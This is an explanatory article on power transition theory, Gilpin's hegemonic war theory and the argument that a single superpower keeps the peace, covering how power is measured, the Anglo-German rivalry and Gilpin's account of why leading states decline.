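# Power transition theory, hegemonic war theory and the argument that a single superpower keeps the peace

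## The argument in outline and the ideas it rests on

Power transition theory and hegemonic war theory are theories in international relations that try to explain why the strongest states sometimes fight each other in very large wars. A.F.K. Organski, an American political scientist, proposed power transition theory in *World Politics* (1958). *The War Ledger* (1980), by Organski and Jacek Kugler, tested it against historical data. Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) set out a theory of hegemonic war, meaning a war among the main states that decides who leads the international system and on what terms. Both theories trace such wars to differential growth, in which power grows faster in some states than in others until a state that had to put up with the existing order becomes strong enough to contest it.

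The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left the United States without an equal. Some scholars then argued that if these wars begin when a rival nears the leading state in power, a leading state with no close rival should not face one. William Wohlforth made the best-known case for this in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), when most commentators expected American dominance to be brief and prone to conflict.

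### Great powers, poles and empires

Gilpin defines a great power as a state strong enough to help set and enforce the basic rules of international life, for itself and for weaker states. Scholars who count great powers usually call them poles. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth give the conventional test in *International Relations Theory and the Consequences of Unipolarity* (2011). A pole must command an especially large share of the resources that states use to get what they want, and it must excel in every component of strength, including population, territory, economic capacity, armed force and competent institutions. Japan and Germany have economies of great-power size, but the political scientist Jennifer Lind (2024) leaves both off her list of great powers because neither seems likely to build armed forces to match.

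Polarity is the number of poles in the system. Ikenberry and colleagues report broad agreement that there were four or more before 1945 (multipolarity), two by about 1950 (bipolarity) and one by the 1990s (unipolarity). These terms describe states' resources, which do not guarantee influence. The United States counted as a pole in 2009 because it produced 23 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates and accounted for 43 per cent of world military spending, while spending only 4.3 per cent of its own GDP on its military.

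A unipolar system differs from an empire, in which the centre rules other societies, because the other societies remain independent states with their own armies and foreign policies. Nuno Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* (2011) defines a unipolar system as a set of separate states with no authority above them and only one great power among them. If the strongest state could control how all the others behaved abroad, Monteiro would call the system hegemonic instead. By this definition, the only unipolar system in history is the one that began when the Cold War ended. Rome does not qualify because it was an empire. Napoleon dominated the European continent but could not overcome the British navy, and the United States of 1945–49 faced a Soviet army that had the advantage on land across Eurasia.

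The original works use different terms for the most powerful state in a system. Gilpin calls it the "hegemon", even where its control over the others is loose, while Organski calls it the "dominant nation". The plainer term "leading state" covers both.

The other states in a unipolar system are independent. The leader has no authority to police them as an imperial government polices its subjects, so they are free to arm, form alliances or attack. Anyone who expects unipolarity to bring peace therefore has to explain why those states would choose not to.

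### Parity and preponderance

Parity is rough equality of power between the leading state and a challenger, meaning a great power that is catching up with the leader and is dissatisfied with the existing order. Many statistical tests set the lower limit of parity at 80 per cent of the leader's power. Preponderance is a lead so large that no single rival could expect to win a war against the leading state. Researchers can calculate parity as a ratio once they have chosen a measure of power, but to identify preponderance they must judge how a hypothetical war would go.

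It is hard to settle on a measure, and the choice greatly affects how close China seems to have been to parity with the United States in 2009. Ikenberry and colleagues give figures for that year in which China's economy was 32 per cent the size of the American one at market exchange rates. World Bank estimates that allow for lower prices in China put it at 62 per cent. Chinese military spending was 15 per cent of American spending. All three figures are well below the 80 per cent threshold for parity, so China had not reached it by any of these measures.

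There is also a wide band between parity and preponderance, so showing that a rival falls short of parity is not enough to show that the leading state is preponderant. Lind puts the Soviet economy, at its peak, at about 44 per cent of the American, which is far short of parity if power is measured by GDP. Yet almost all scholars of the Cold War describe it as bipolar, and the Soviet Union competed militarily and diplomatically with the United States for decades.

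### Why the two theories reverse the older view

For centuries, most diplomats and scholars believed that equal power keeps the peace. Organski and Kugler reduce balance-of-power theory to three beliefs: equal power makes peace more likely, unequal power leads to war, and the stronger side is the likely attacker.

The reasoning starts from the assumption that every state wants as much power as it can get. A state with a clear advantage will therefore attack weaker neighbours while it can. The neighbours expect this and ally with one another until no state or bloc is strong enough to overwhelm the rest, and attacking is no longer worthwhile. In this theory, balance depends entirely on alliances, because each state's own strength is more or less fixed. A government that wants to become stronger quickly has to gain an ally or draw one away from the other side. If the blocs are still unequal,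 an uncommitted power joins the weaker one, as many historians believe Britain did in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

On this view, a lone superpower is dangerous because it has strong reasons to exploit its advantage and the other states have strong reasons to combine against it. Kenneth Waltz, the leading theorist of this school in the late twentieth century, therefore expected other great powers to emerge and restore a balance after the Cold War.

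Organski and Kugler object that defenders of the older theory never explain why Britain, the supposed balancer, would be exempt from the rule that every state presses its advantage. They add that the desire for power varies between states and over time. Sweden, for example, was once a feared aggressor and later became a model of peacefulness. Their main objection is that a state's strength depends mostly on the size of its population, the productivity of its economy and its government's ability to collect and use resources. All of these can change a great deal within a few generations, and alliance treaties do little to prevent that.

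Changing that assumption reverses the predictions. Organski and Kugler expect war to be more likely when contending groups of states are about equal, and peace to be most secure when the satisfied side is much stronger. The likely attacker is the weaker party, a dissatisfied state that grew strong after others had already divided up the benefits of the existing order.

Gilpin quotes the economist Ralph Hawtrey on one reason why a lopsided distribution of power might be peaceful, which is that the weaker side gives way without a fight when both sides know who would win. Organski was not the first to argue that imbalance could make states safer. Collective security, the principle behind the peace settlement after the First World War, called for an overwhelming coalition of all states against any aggressor. But such a coalition exists only if many governments keep their promises at the critical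 moment. In power transition theory, the imbalance exists before any crisis because it comes from the size and development of the leading state and its supporters.

Gilpin (1988), in *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, also describes a stable system as one with a clear ranking of power and an unchallenged leader. But in the 1981 book Gilpin treats the number of great powers as less important than changes in their relative strength, and a footnote calls power transition theory a "more restricted version" of the law of uneven growth. Changing the system becomes easier for a rising state as it gains strength, and it tries once the expected gains exceed the expected losses. This calculation gives no special importance to equality with the leader, so a government might act at 60 per cent of the leader's strength or wait until well after overtaking it.

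The two theories agree that equality of power is dangerous, or at least no safeguard, but they disagree about why. The cause could be parity itself, the speed of the change, or dissatisfaction. These often occur together, which makes their effects hard to tell apart, but they don't have to. A contented state may reach parity without a quarrel, and a dissatisfied one may grow quickly and still be far behind.

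### The argument in four steps

Stated as a chain, the unipolar peace argument runs as follows.

1. Power grows at different rates in different states, so their relative strength shifts over time.
2. When a dissatisfied state comes close to the leading state's power, a major war between them becomes much more likely.
3. Where no state is close to the leading state's power, that kind of war does not occur.
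4. A sufficiently large lead therefore keeps the peace among the most powerful states.

Long-run data on output, population and military spending bear on the claim about growth. Hardly anyone doubts that growth is uneven, but we need evidence on how uneven it is, what causes the differences, and whether a leader can stay ahead for long. Artificial intelligence (AI) reopens the question because it may change the growth rates on which this first step depends. A country that gained far more from AI than its rivals could widen an existing lead, or close a gap, faster than earlier technologies allowed.

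Uneven growth also creates a problem for the conclusion, because the same process that produces challengers can erode any lead, however large. A peace that rests on a lead lasts only as long as the lead does. Monteiro accordingly treats whether unipolarity lasts and whether it is peaceful as separate questions. Someone could accept all four steps and still expect the peace to end within a generation.

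To test whether parity brings war, researchers can compare pairs of states over long periods and see whether wars start more often when the two are nearly equal. Cases in which one state overtook another without fighting matter as much as the wars. Researchers also need a way to measure dissatisfaction before a war starts. If the only evidence that a state was dissatisfied is that it went to war, the theory cannot be disproved. Diplomatic archives can help show which side wanted the war. A rising state that attacks to claim its due fits Organski and Kugler's account, whereas a leading state that attacks to stop the rise has a different motive, even if the power ratio is the same.

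The third step does not follow from the second, though it looks like a restatement of it. Ice on the road causes crashes, but drivers also crash on dry roads. Getting from "parity brings war" to "no parity, no war" requires showing that parity, or something close to it, is necessary for war. Gilpin's 1988 essay comes closest to this by calling the structure of the system a necessary but not sufficient cause of hegemonic war. But that claim covers only hegemonic war. Gilpin thinks most other wars come about through escalation, as distrustful governments react to each other's moves until they are fighting. A long lead over the next state does not obviously protect against that.

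The best evidence on this step would be wars that great powers fought against a much stronger leading state. Lind's study is relevant, although it does not count wars. It uses an agreed list of great powers between 1820 and 1990 and finds that many of them competed hard with the leading state despite having only a quarter or a third of its GDP. Lind concludes that great powers need "nowhere near parity" to mount a political and military challenge. If that is right, a country needs a much larger lead to be safe from challenge than the 80 per cent line suggests, and step 3 holds only for leads that few leading states have had.

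The conclusion, step 4, can also be made true by definition. A war between great powers requires at least two of them, and a unipolar system has only one. Monteiro accepts that great-power war is impossible under unipolarity for this reason, but that doesn't show whether a lead in power prevents anything. To be a claim about the world, the argument has to cover states that are strong without being poles, such as Russia, or China in the 1990s. The claim must be that the leader's strength discourages these states from fighting the leader, fighting each other, or trying to become the leader's equals.

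Wohlforth means it in this fuller sense, and as a matter of degree. Wohlforth (2012), replying to Monteiro, repeats that unipolarity removes rivalry for leadership and coalitions against the leader, but does not end all conflict. Wohlforth also concedes that low levels of conflict among the major powers depend partly on the leading state's choice to keep providing security in important regions. Power transition scholars similarly make peace depend on what the leading state does as well as on the size of its lead. The publisher's summary of *Parity and War*, a volume to which Organski and Kugler contributed, raises the prospect of a century of peace under a single superpower if American guidance is effective.

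There is little evidence on the fourth step because there have been so few years of unipolarity to observe. Monteiro adds up the years each state spent as a great power after 1816 and finds 791 under multipolarity, 88 under bipolarity and, by 2011, 22 under unipolarity, all by the United States. Nuclear weapons existed throughout the unipolar period and may account for some of the peace among the strongest states.

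Scholars disagree about whether the unipolar period has ended. Lind argues that China has become a superpower over the past two decades and that the world is bipolar again. Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth maintain that the world is neither bipolar nor multipolar and is not about to become either. A rejoinder on the website of the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, calls unipolarity "an artifact of the past". Both sides accept that the United States is still the strongest country, but they disagree about how strong the second country must be to count as a pole. Whether the unipolar peace argument applies today depends on the answer.

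## How uneven growth produces a challenger, according to Organski

Organski pictured the states of the world as a pyramid, with one dominant nation at the top, a few great powers below it, then a larger number of middle powers, many small states and, when *World Politics* appeared in 1958, colonies at the base. Most of the strong states near the top also benefit from the way the world is run. In the encyclopedia article *Power Transition*, written in the 1960s, Organski calls this arrangement an international order, with recognised leaders, a recognised division of power and wealth, and recognised rules of trade, diplomacy and war. Economic and military ties bind its members so closely that a country can hardly leave without large changes at home. The leading state can therefore rely on its supporters for long periods, and governments cannot restore a balance by switching sides, as the older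 theory expects them to.

Most dissatisfied states are near the bottom of the pyramid and too weak to threaten the order. The order is in danger only when a state is both strong and dissatisfied. Strong states usually benefit from the order, so Organski explains the challenger as a state that started lower in the pyramid and grew strong.

Some scholars doubt that such a pyramid has ever existed. Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, find that no state has been able, for any extended period, to order the system to suit itself at the expense of the other major powers. If they are right, rising states have not been rebelling against rules imposed by a single leader. The objection does less damage to Organski's account of growth, because a state could still outgrow its rivals.

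### The three stages of national development

Organski first used "power transition" to describe a change within a country as it industrialises. The better-known meaning, in which one state catches up with another and passes it, came later. "Overtaking" is a clearer word for that.

A country begins in the stage of potential power. Most people live by subsistence farming, skills and capital are scarce, and the government is inefficient and has little to do with ordinary people except to tax them. Such a country is weak compared with any industrial one, but it could become very strong if its population is large. Other governments know this, and Organski thought they were already deferring to India somewhat because of the power it might have later.

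In the second stage, transitional growth in power, the country industrialises and output per worker rises. The death rate falls sharply, so the population usually grows fast, and a larger and more efficient bureaucracy brings more of the country under central control. These changes reinforce one another, because the government can now draw on more people who each produce more. Nationalism is often strong in the same years, so the public may become more assertive just as the state gains the means to act.

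The third stage is power maturity, which the United States and western Europe had reached by the time Organski wrote. A mature country keeps growing, but more slowly, and it loses power relative to countries still in the second stage. Organski presented this slowdown as the experience of the Western countries so far, and left open whether the Soviet Union and China would slow down in the same way.

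*Power Transition* argues that the distribution of power need not have changed much if every country had industrialised at the same time and speed. But industry began in England and spread unevenly, and one country after another went through a sudden spurt. The effect of a spurt on the ranking depends on the country's speed and, above all, on its size. For example, if a mature leading state has 100 million people and a latecomer has 400 million, the latecomer's economy is a fifth as large when its output per head is a twentieth of the leader's. It draws level once its output per head reaches a quarter of the leader's, when its people are still much poorer and it may have years of fast growth ahead. A country of 10 million could never draw level, because it would need ten times the leader's output per head.

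Population therefore roughly indicates which countries could become challengers, long before any of them is strong. Kim and Gates (2015) point out in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China* that Organski predicted China's rise in 1958 but was much more cautious about predicting a war between China and the United States.

A leading state cannot easily stop a challenger's rise by defeating it in war. Organski and Kugler studied how countries recovered from major wars and found that the losers made up their losses in less than two decades. By then all the combatants were about where they would have been without the war. They called this recovery the phoenix factor. If it holds generally, a leader that defeats a rising state gains at most about twenty years.

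Organski also limited the theory to the period from about 1750, before which no country was industrial, to perhaps 2050, by which time industry might have spread everywhere. He allowed that balance-of-power theory might work better for the age of kings and dynasties before 1750, because rulers could change sides freely and gained strength mainly through alliances and conquest. Once every country is industrial, there are no latecomers left to become challengers, so new challengers would have to arise from some other cause of uneven growth.

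Organski thought automation might give mature countries a further burst of power and prolong their lead, though he expected it to destroy the nation-state in the end. He made this remark only in passing, but it exposes a gap in his scheme. The three stages describe a single climb followed by a slowdown, and do not cover what happens when a new technology restarts rapid growth in the country already at the top.

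### Measuring power

To say that one state has caught up with another, researchers need a measure of power. Organski and the demographer Kingsley Davis used a very simple one:

Power = population × output per head

Multiplying population by output per head gives total output, or gross national product (GNP). GNP might serve as a measure of power because population indicates how many people can work or fight, and output per head indicates how much each can contribute. If workers in one country are twice as productive as those in another, the second country needs twice as many workers to match the first.

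GNP measures what a society produces, but a government can use only the part it collects. Organski and Kugler (1977), in *Estimating Outcomes and Consequences of Interstate Wars*, showed how misleading GNP can therefore be as a measure of power. Israel defeated Egypt in the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, although it had only 39 per cent of the two countries' combined GNP on the eve of the war. Its share was even lower, at 27 per cent, on a rival index by J. David Singer and colleagues, which averages countries' shares of population, city dwellers, energy use, iron production, troops and military spending.

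Organski and Kugler thought the missing factor was political capacity, a government's ability to reach its people and extract resources from them. A dictatorship can have as much of it as a democracy, or more. Organski and Kugler could not find good enough data on how far governments reached into society, so they relied on taxes to measure capacity.

The share of national output that a government collects in tax is, by itself, a poor measure of its ability to tax its people. Saudi Arabia had large revenues because it sold oil, while a poor farming country might collect a small share even though its officials were doing all they could. Organski and Kugler therefore compared each government's actual tax share with the share expected from the structure of its economy.

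They estimated the expected share by regression, a statistical method for finding how one quantity tends to vary with several others. The main predictors were the shares of output that came from exports, farming and mining. Exports pass through a few channels where officials can easily value and tax them, and mining usually involves a few large firms. Subsistence farmers eat most of what they grow, so their output is hard to value and even harder to collect. The final equation, which uses data from 1950 to 1975, appears in *Index of Political Development*, the appendix to *The War Ledger*. The equation includes a time trend. It also adjusts separately for centrally planned economies, because adding China, North Vietnam and North Korea to the sample had reversed the estimated effects of exports and mining.

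Dividing the actual tax share by the expected share gives an index called tax effort. A value of 1 means that a government collects what is normal for an economy like its own. The 1977 version of the full power formula is:

Power = GNP × (tax effort)^1.75 + foreign aid × (tax effort of the recipient)

Organski and Kugler raised tax effort to the power of 1.75 because a government has to collect resources and then get them to where it wants to use them, and they could measure only the collecting. Squaring tax effort would have let it stand for both tasks equally, but they judged the second task to be somewhat easier, so they used a smaller exponent. They multiplied foreign aid by tax effort only once because the government doesn't have to collect it.

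The exponent makes a large difference. If a government collects 30 per cent of output where 20 per cent would be normal, its tax effort is 1.5 and its GNP is counted at about twice its actual size. If another government collects 14 per cent where 20 per cent would be normal, its tax effort is 0.7 and its GNP is counted at 54 per cent of its actual size. The first country could then match the second even if the second had almost four times its output.

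On this measure Israel overtook Egypt in 1957 and was close to the combined strength of Egypt, Syria and Jordan for much of the following decade. This matches what happened on the battlefield far better than the GNP figures do. But the measure also puts Israel behind Egypt around 1967 and 1968, the time of Israel's most decisive victory. Organski and Kugler deliberately picked wars that the older measures got wrong, so the improvement is less impressive than it would be in a random sample. The regression leaves 40 per cent of the variation in tax shares unexplained. They attribute all of this to politics, but some of it may come from poor data or from economic differences that the equation omits.

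Organski and Kugler warned against using the index for developed countries, because a rich government may tax less than it could if voters prefer low taxes or private bodies provide services. They made an exception for Israel because it was constantly preparing for war. GNP alone therefore has to measure power in most contests at the top of the pyramid. Researchers have since developed the index into a measure called relative political capacity. The version in TransResearch Consortium's *Political performance measures* has three parts. Extraction is the old tax measure, reach is a government's ability to mobilise its population, and allocation compares its spending with the mix that would do most for economic growth.

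Even with these faults, political capacity helps explain how a challenger can become much stronger in a few years without a comparable change in its GNP, because a government can acquire it much faster than a country can industrialise. Organski and Kugler's example is China, which was exhausted by civil war in 1949 but soon afterwards fought the United States to a draw in Korea. Its population and productivity had barely changed, but it now had a government able to mobilise peasants and collect savings from the whole country.

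### Britain and Germany before 1914

Germany's rise against Britain is the standard example of the theory. In 1989 Kugler and Organski published a table of the major powers' shares of their combined output. The last column below divides Germany's share by Britain's.

| Year | Germany (%) | Britain (%) | Germany as a percentage of Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1890 | 15.7 | 19.3 | 81 |
| 1900 | 16.4 | 17.8 | 92 |
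| 1913 | 17.0 | 14.3 | 119 |

Germany had already crossed the usual 80 per cent threshold for parity by 1890, and it overtook Britain some time between 1900 and 1913. These figures are hard to reconcile with one of Organski's own examples, the "great century" of British peace from 1815 to 1914, which *Power Transition* cites as proof that preponderance prevents war. By these figures, Britain was not preponderant over Germany for at least the last 24 years of that century, yet the two countries remained at peace during those years.

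The table also shows that Germany gained on Britain mostly because Britain's share of the total fell. Over 23 years, Germany's share grew by only 1.3 percentage points, while Britain's fell by 5. Britain's share could fall even while its output grew, as long as the group's output grew faster. The other major powers' combined share rose from 65.0 to 68.7 per cent, so more than one country was gaining on Britain, and a theory about a single pair of states has to explain why the danger came from Germany.

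### Why a challenger must also be dissatisfied

Organski uses dissatisfaction to explain why only some rising states challenge the leader. A state is dissatisfied when it judges that the existing rules and division of benefits give it less than its due. In his account, a newly industrial country finds that earlier industrialisers have left it too small a place. It first asks for more by peaceful means, and past challengers turned to war when this did not get them enough. The United States outgrew Britain, but it belonged to the same international order and took over its leadership without attacking Britain. Organski contrasts it with Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, which led competing orders.

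The stages of growth explain when a state becomes able to mount a challenge, but not why one latecomer resents the order and another is content to inherit it. Germany and the United States both industrialized late, so lateness alone cannot be the reason. Greve and Levy (2017), in *Power Transitions, Status Dissatisfaction, and War*, argue that one important component of dissatisfaction is status, the standing that other states are willing to grant. They study Japan before its war with China in 1894–95, when threats to its economy and security, as well as concerns about status, pushed it to challenge the existing arrangements. A government that wants recognition may not be satisfied with better terms of trade, so it matters which grievance a rising state has. Greve and Levy also think scholars have measured dissatisfaction poorly, a problem that affects every statistical test of the theory.

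### Who attacks at each stage

Kugler and Zagare (1990), in *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence*, turned this account into a sequence of five stages, separate from the three stages of national development. The sequence begins when the leading state is far ahead of the challenger and ends when the challenger is far ahead.

| Stage | Balance of power | Who would attack | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
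| 1 | Leading state preponderant | Neither | The challenger yields to any demand |
| 2 | Leading state stronger | Neither | Peace; the challenger could resist an attack |
| 3 | Parity | Either | Mutual deterrence or war |
| 4 | Challenger stronger | The challenger | War if the old leader resists |
| 5 | Challenger preponderant | Neither | The old leader yields to any demand |

At stage 2 in the table, the stronger state is content because the order already favours it, and the dissatisfied state is too weak to force a change. At stage 4 the dissatisfied state is the stronger one, so it has both a reason to attack and a good chance of winning. Organski originally expected challengers to attack shortly before they drew level, which would put the danger in stage 2, but he and Kugler later gave up that view on historical grounds.

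Kugler and Zagare used a simple game to find out what happens at parity. Each state can leave the status quo alone or challenge it. Each most prefers to challenge and have the other give in (4), followed by keeping the status quo (3), fighting (2) and giving in itself (1). The numbers show only the order of preference. If one state challenges, the other will fight, because it prefers fighting to giving in. The first state then ends up with a war, which it likes less than the status quo. If both governments foresee this, neither challenges.

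This result depends on governments thinking several moves ahead. If they had to choose only once, without seeing each other's choice, each would do better by challenging no matter what the other did, and they would end up at war.

Kugler and Zagare then let leaders misjudge their own strength. In their model, a "risk-acceptant" leader overrates it. At parity, the risk-acceptant leader of a dissatisfied state believes the other side is weaker and will give in. If the other side sees the balance correctly, it fights a war that neither would have started with accurate information. If its leader is "risk-averse" and underrates its strength, it gives in. So parity leads to war in this model only when a dissatisfied, overconfident government meets one that will not back down. A satisfied government does not challenge even when it overrates its strength.

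The model is more exact about motives than about power. Kugler and Zagare declined to put numbers on the boundaries between the stages and instead defined them loosely in terms of nuclear war. A preponderant state faces an opponent with minimal ability to hurt it. A superior state could win but would suffer significant losses, and parity means each side could destroy the other. "Preponderance" is narrower here than usual, because a leader at stage 2 may be sure of beating any single rival and still face terrible losses.

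The nuclear definitions also aren't tied to GNP. A country with a small economy and a large nuclear arsenal could be at parity with the leading state under these definitions but far behind it in GNP. Using the five stages as a timetable for economic growth is therefore risky.

### If the leading state wants more

The theory's prediction of peace at stage 2 depends on the assumption that the leading state is satisfied. Kugler and Zagare show this by comparing the theory with the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's expected-utility model, in which governments attack if they expect to gain by it. That model doesn't assume the leader is satisfied, and with the same balance of power it predicts a limited conflict at stage 2, because the stronger side demands more than the weaker one will concede.

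The obvious argument for the assumption is that the leading state had the largest part in making the rules, so it has less reason than any other state to overturn them. Kugler and Zagare say in a footnote that the literature on systemic change supports this.

But a government can benefit from an arrangement and still want a better one. An essay published by E-International Relations calls it an error to assume that the leading state is satisfied, and argues that researchers should measure its satisfaction as they would any other state's. Many of the usual indicators compare other states with the leader, which makes the leader satisfied by definition. The objection is especially strong if states always seek more power, as one school of realist theory holds, because even the leading state would then want more.

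Kugler and Zagare work out what a dissatisfied leader would do. At stage 1 it imposes its will, and the weaker side protests but offers only token resistance. At stage 2 a cautious leader leaves things as they are. A less cautious one makes demands, and the weaker state gives in unless it overrates its own strength, in which case war follows. So a dissatisfied leader's advantage can prevent war, but only if it is so large that the other side is nearly helpless. Where rivals can still do serious damage, as any state with a secure nuclear arsenal can, peace depends partly on what the leader wants.

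Even the claim that weaker opponents are helpless is doubtful. Organski and Kugler developed their measure of political capacity because North Vietnam, which looked hopelessly weak when measured by GNP, had fought the United States to a standstill. A government that believes it is preponderant may be wrong about its opponent's ability to resist.

A leading state may also become dissatisfied without wanting anything new. In the expected-utility approach that Kugler and Zagare build on, a government considers whether it expects the status quo to improve or worsen. A leader that likes the present rules but expects a challenger to rewrite them could therefore count as dissatisfied. At stage 2 it would also be the stronger side and would have a reason to attack before the balance of power changed.

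## How an outdated international order leads to war, according to Gilpin

In Gilpin's theory, both the leading state and the challenger have reasons to start a war, whereas in Organski's only the challenger does, because the leading state is satisfied. The rules, borders and privileges of an international order usually date from the last great war, and they suit the states that were strongest when it ended. Power then shifts while the order stays much the same. The rising state could now get better terms, and the old terms cost the leading state more to defend. Gilpin calls this mismatch between the order and the distribution of power "disequilibrium".

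### Five propositions

*War and Change in World Politics* builds its argument on five propositions, which Gilpin adapted from economics:

1. An international system is stable as long as no state thinks it would profit from trying to change it.
2. A state tries to change the system when it expects to gain more than it spends.
3. It goes on expanding its territory, influence or economic reach until the next step would cost at least as much as it brings in.
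4. After that, the cost of holding its position tends to rise faster than its ability to pay.
5. If nobody corrects the disequilibrium, the system changes, and the new order reflects the new distribution of power.

Gilpin assumes that governments behave as if they made such calculations, although he does not believe they really do. Economists make the same assumption about shoppers.

Gilpin's first proposition allows a system to be stable even when states are dissatisfied with it. Every state could gain from some change in the system, but the cost of forcing one deters most of them. As a state grows, that cost falls relative to its income. A war that would take half of one country's annual income would take only a tenth of the income of a country five times as rich. Gilpin compares this with the law of demand, since states demand more change as they grow, just as people buy more of something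 when it becomes cheaper. A new weapon or better transport can have a similar effect by making conquest more rewarding, even if no state has grown.

Gilpin's third proposition explains why expansion stops. A state with some advantage over its neighbours expands quickly at first. Later gains bring in less and cost more to hold, so its growth follows an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then flattens. States once expanded mainly by conquest, but modern states have relied more on trade and investment.

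Whether a state takes its opportunities also depends on who inside it would gain. Gilpin's examples come from Polybius, a Greek historian of the second century BC. Spartan law produced excellent soldiers but gave them no economic reason to conquer anyone. Roman citizens who served in the army could win glory and, in the later Republic, land. A country may therefore become stronger without challenging the international order if expansion would hurt its ruling groups.

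### What falls out of line with power

Gilpin compares the parts of an international order with those of a domestic one. Prestige serves the same purpose as authority, the division of territory resembles property rights, and the rules of diplomacy, war and trade resemble law. The international economy, like a domestic one, favours some members over others. The peace treaties that followed great wars, such as those of Westphalia in 1648 and Vienna in 1815, adjusted these arrangements to the balance of power at the time. The arrangements then changed much more slowly than the balance of power did.

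Gilpin uses "prestige" to mean a reputation for power, especially military power. Governments rely on it constantly, because a state that others believe to be strong can usually get its way without fighting. But states earn most of their prestige by winning wars, so reputations go out of date during a long peace. A state that has outgrown its reputation gets less in negotiations than it thinks it could win by force. Gilpin follows Hawtrey, who thought that a country fights when it believes its diplomatic standing is below its real strength.

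Gilpin's account of prestige resembles Greve and Levy's account of status, except that he treats prestige as an estimate of how well a state would do in a war. If a government wants recognition for its own sake, other states can grant it, but neither side can be sure that an estimate of how a war would go is right until they fight one.

Gilpin is not entirely consistent about what governments believe when they go to war. He draws on Hawtrey's account, in which wars happen because strength is hard to measure. Elsewhere in the book he argues that states most often go to war because they feel certain of gaining by it, and disagrees with Waltz, who blamed uncertainty and miscalculation. The two views are easiest to reconcile if at least one side is wrongly certain of gaining, like the overconfident leaders in Kugler and Zagare's model.

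### Why leading states decline

The fourth proposition matters most for the unipolar peace argument because it concerns the leader's ability to stay ahead. Gilpin divides a country's income between protection (mainly the cost of security), consumption and investment. A leading state has to spend heavily on protection. If it invests less to cover this spending, its economy grows more slowly and protection becomes harder to afford the next year. If it cuts consumption instead, it risks unrest at home.

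A leading state can get into trouble even if the cost of its position abroad grows only slightly faster than its income. Suppose the state spends 10 per cent of its income on that position. If its income grows by 2 per cent a year and the cost by 4 per cent, the share doubles to 20 per cent in about 36 years.

Gilpin attributes such a gap partly to causes inside the country. Every burst of innovation eventually runs out, and rich economies shift from manufacturing to services, where productivity tends to grow more slowly. Citizens also come to expect more consumer goods and more from the state. Gilpin finds some truth in the ancient complaint that wealth corrupts a people and makes them unwilling to make sacrifices, though he warns against taking it at face value.

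The leading state also declines for reasons outside its borders. Its allies have little reason to pay their share of defending the order, because it will defend the order in its own interest whatever they do. Its weapons and production methods also spread to other countries, which can adopt proven techniques without paying for the research. Gilpin thinks a leader can slow this spread but never stop it, whether the technique is the electronic computer or Greek fire, a secret incendiary weapon of the Byzantine Empire. States at the edge of the system often benefit most, because they are close enough to learn from the leader but far enough away to avoid the wars at the centre.

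The Dutch Republic went through much of this in the seventeenth century. It led Europe in finance and industry, but foreign enemies forced it to spend more on fleets and armies. The land taxes that paid for them pushed up the price of food, so workers demanded higher wages and Dutch goods became less competitive. Britain overtook the Republic, although the Dutch did not become poor.

The evidence that military costs ruin a leading state is weaker for recent times. Gilpin accepts that these costs now take a smaller share of national income and are less likely than before to grow faster than it. In 2009 the United States spent a modest share of its GDP on its military, which is consistent with this. If a modern leading state loses its lead, the spread of technology and faster growth elsewhere are more likely causes than its military budget.

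### What a declining leader can do

A leading state in this position can raise more resources or reduce its costs. Gilpin treats preventive war as a way of reducing costs because it removes the rival that is driving them up. A preventive war is one that a state starts now because it expects to be weaker relative to its rival later. All these responses have historical precedents and are risky.

| Response | Example | Main danger |
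|---|---|---|
| Raise taxes or tribute | The French monarchy before 1789 | Revolt, and less money for investment |
| Innovate to make better use of resources | Imperial China | Vested interests block reform |
| Fight a preventive war | Sparta against Athens | Leaders lose control of the war |
| Expand to a border that is cheaper to defend | Rome in its later phase of expansion | Even more commitments |
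| Abandon some commitments | The Byzantine withdrawal from the western provinces | Allies and rivals see weakness |
| Share the costs with an ally | Rome and the Goths | The ally grows stronger and changes sides |
| Make concessions to the rising state | Britain and the United States before 1914 | The rising state asks for more |

Gilpin considers innovation the most satisfactory response to decline, but societies find reform harder as they age. Few leading states give up commitments voluntarily, because doing so shows that they are declining.

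Gilpin's main example of a leader that managed it is Britain before 1914. In the 1890s Britain accepted American primacy in the Caribbean. It allied with Japan in 1902, then settled its disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. These agreements let Britain concentrate on preparing for a war with Germany, whose new battle fleet threatened its command of the sea. The British and German governments tried to settle their naval rivalry but failed, because each feared that a compromise would make its security depend on the other.

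Gilpin concludes that states can often adjust an existing order peacefully, but that no leading state has willingly given up its leadership to avoid a war. Organski treats the American succession to Britain as peaceful. In Gilpin's account, the United States took over through the two world wars, although it fought them on Britain's side. The succession therefore counts as a peaceful overtaking if researchers compare pairs of states, but as a change of leader through war if they study the whole system.

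### What makes a war hegemonic

In a hegemonic war, the leading state and the challenger fight each other directly, and nearly every other state joins one side or the other. They fight with few limits because the outcome decides who will run the international system. Gilpin finds that three conditions usually precede such a war. States can no longer expand without coming into conflict, one or more of the great powers fears that its position will worsen with time, and leaders are losing control of events.

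The last condition is hard to reconcile with a theory about costs and benefits. In *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, Gilpin doubts that any statesman would think the gains from a hegemonic war worth its eventual costs. If so, governments that calculated correctly would never choose one. He argues that governments instead choose a smaller war and then cannot contain it.

It is also unclear which wars count as hegemonic. For modern times, the 1981 book lists the Thirty Years' War, the wars of Louis XIV, those of the French Revolution and Napoleon, and the two world wars. The 1988 article leaves out the wars of Louis XIV and treats the Second World War as a continuation of the First, which reduces the list to three. With so few cases, adding or removing one could change any pattern a researcher finds. Gilpin also identifies these wars partly by their effects, so his claim that they transform the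 system is partly true by definition.

### The Peloponnesian War

Gilpin's model case is the war between Athens and Sparta that began in 431 BC and lasted, with a break, until 404. The Athenian historian Thucydides thought its real cause was the growth of Athenian power and the fear this aroused in Sparta. Gilpin also explains why Athens grew and Sparta did not.

Until the Greeks defeated the Persian invasions early in the fifth century BC, power in Greece depended on farmland and infantry, and Sparta had the strongest army. Commerce and sea power then became more important, and Sparta was short of both. Trade could supply the money that navies needed for ships and sailors. City walls, a recent introduction, protected Athens from a Spartan army that it could not have beaten in the field.

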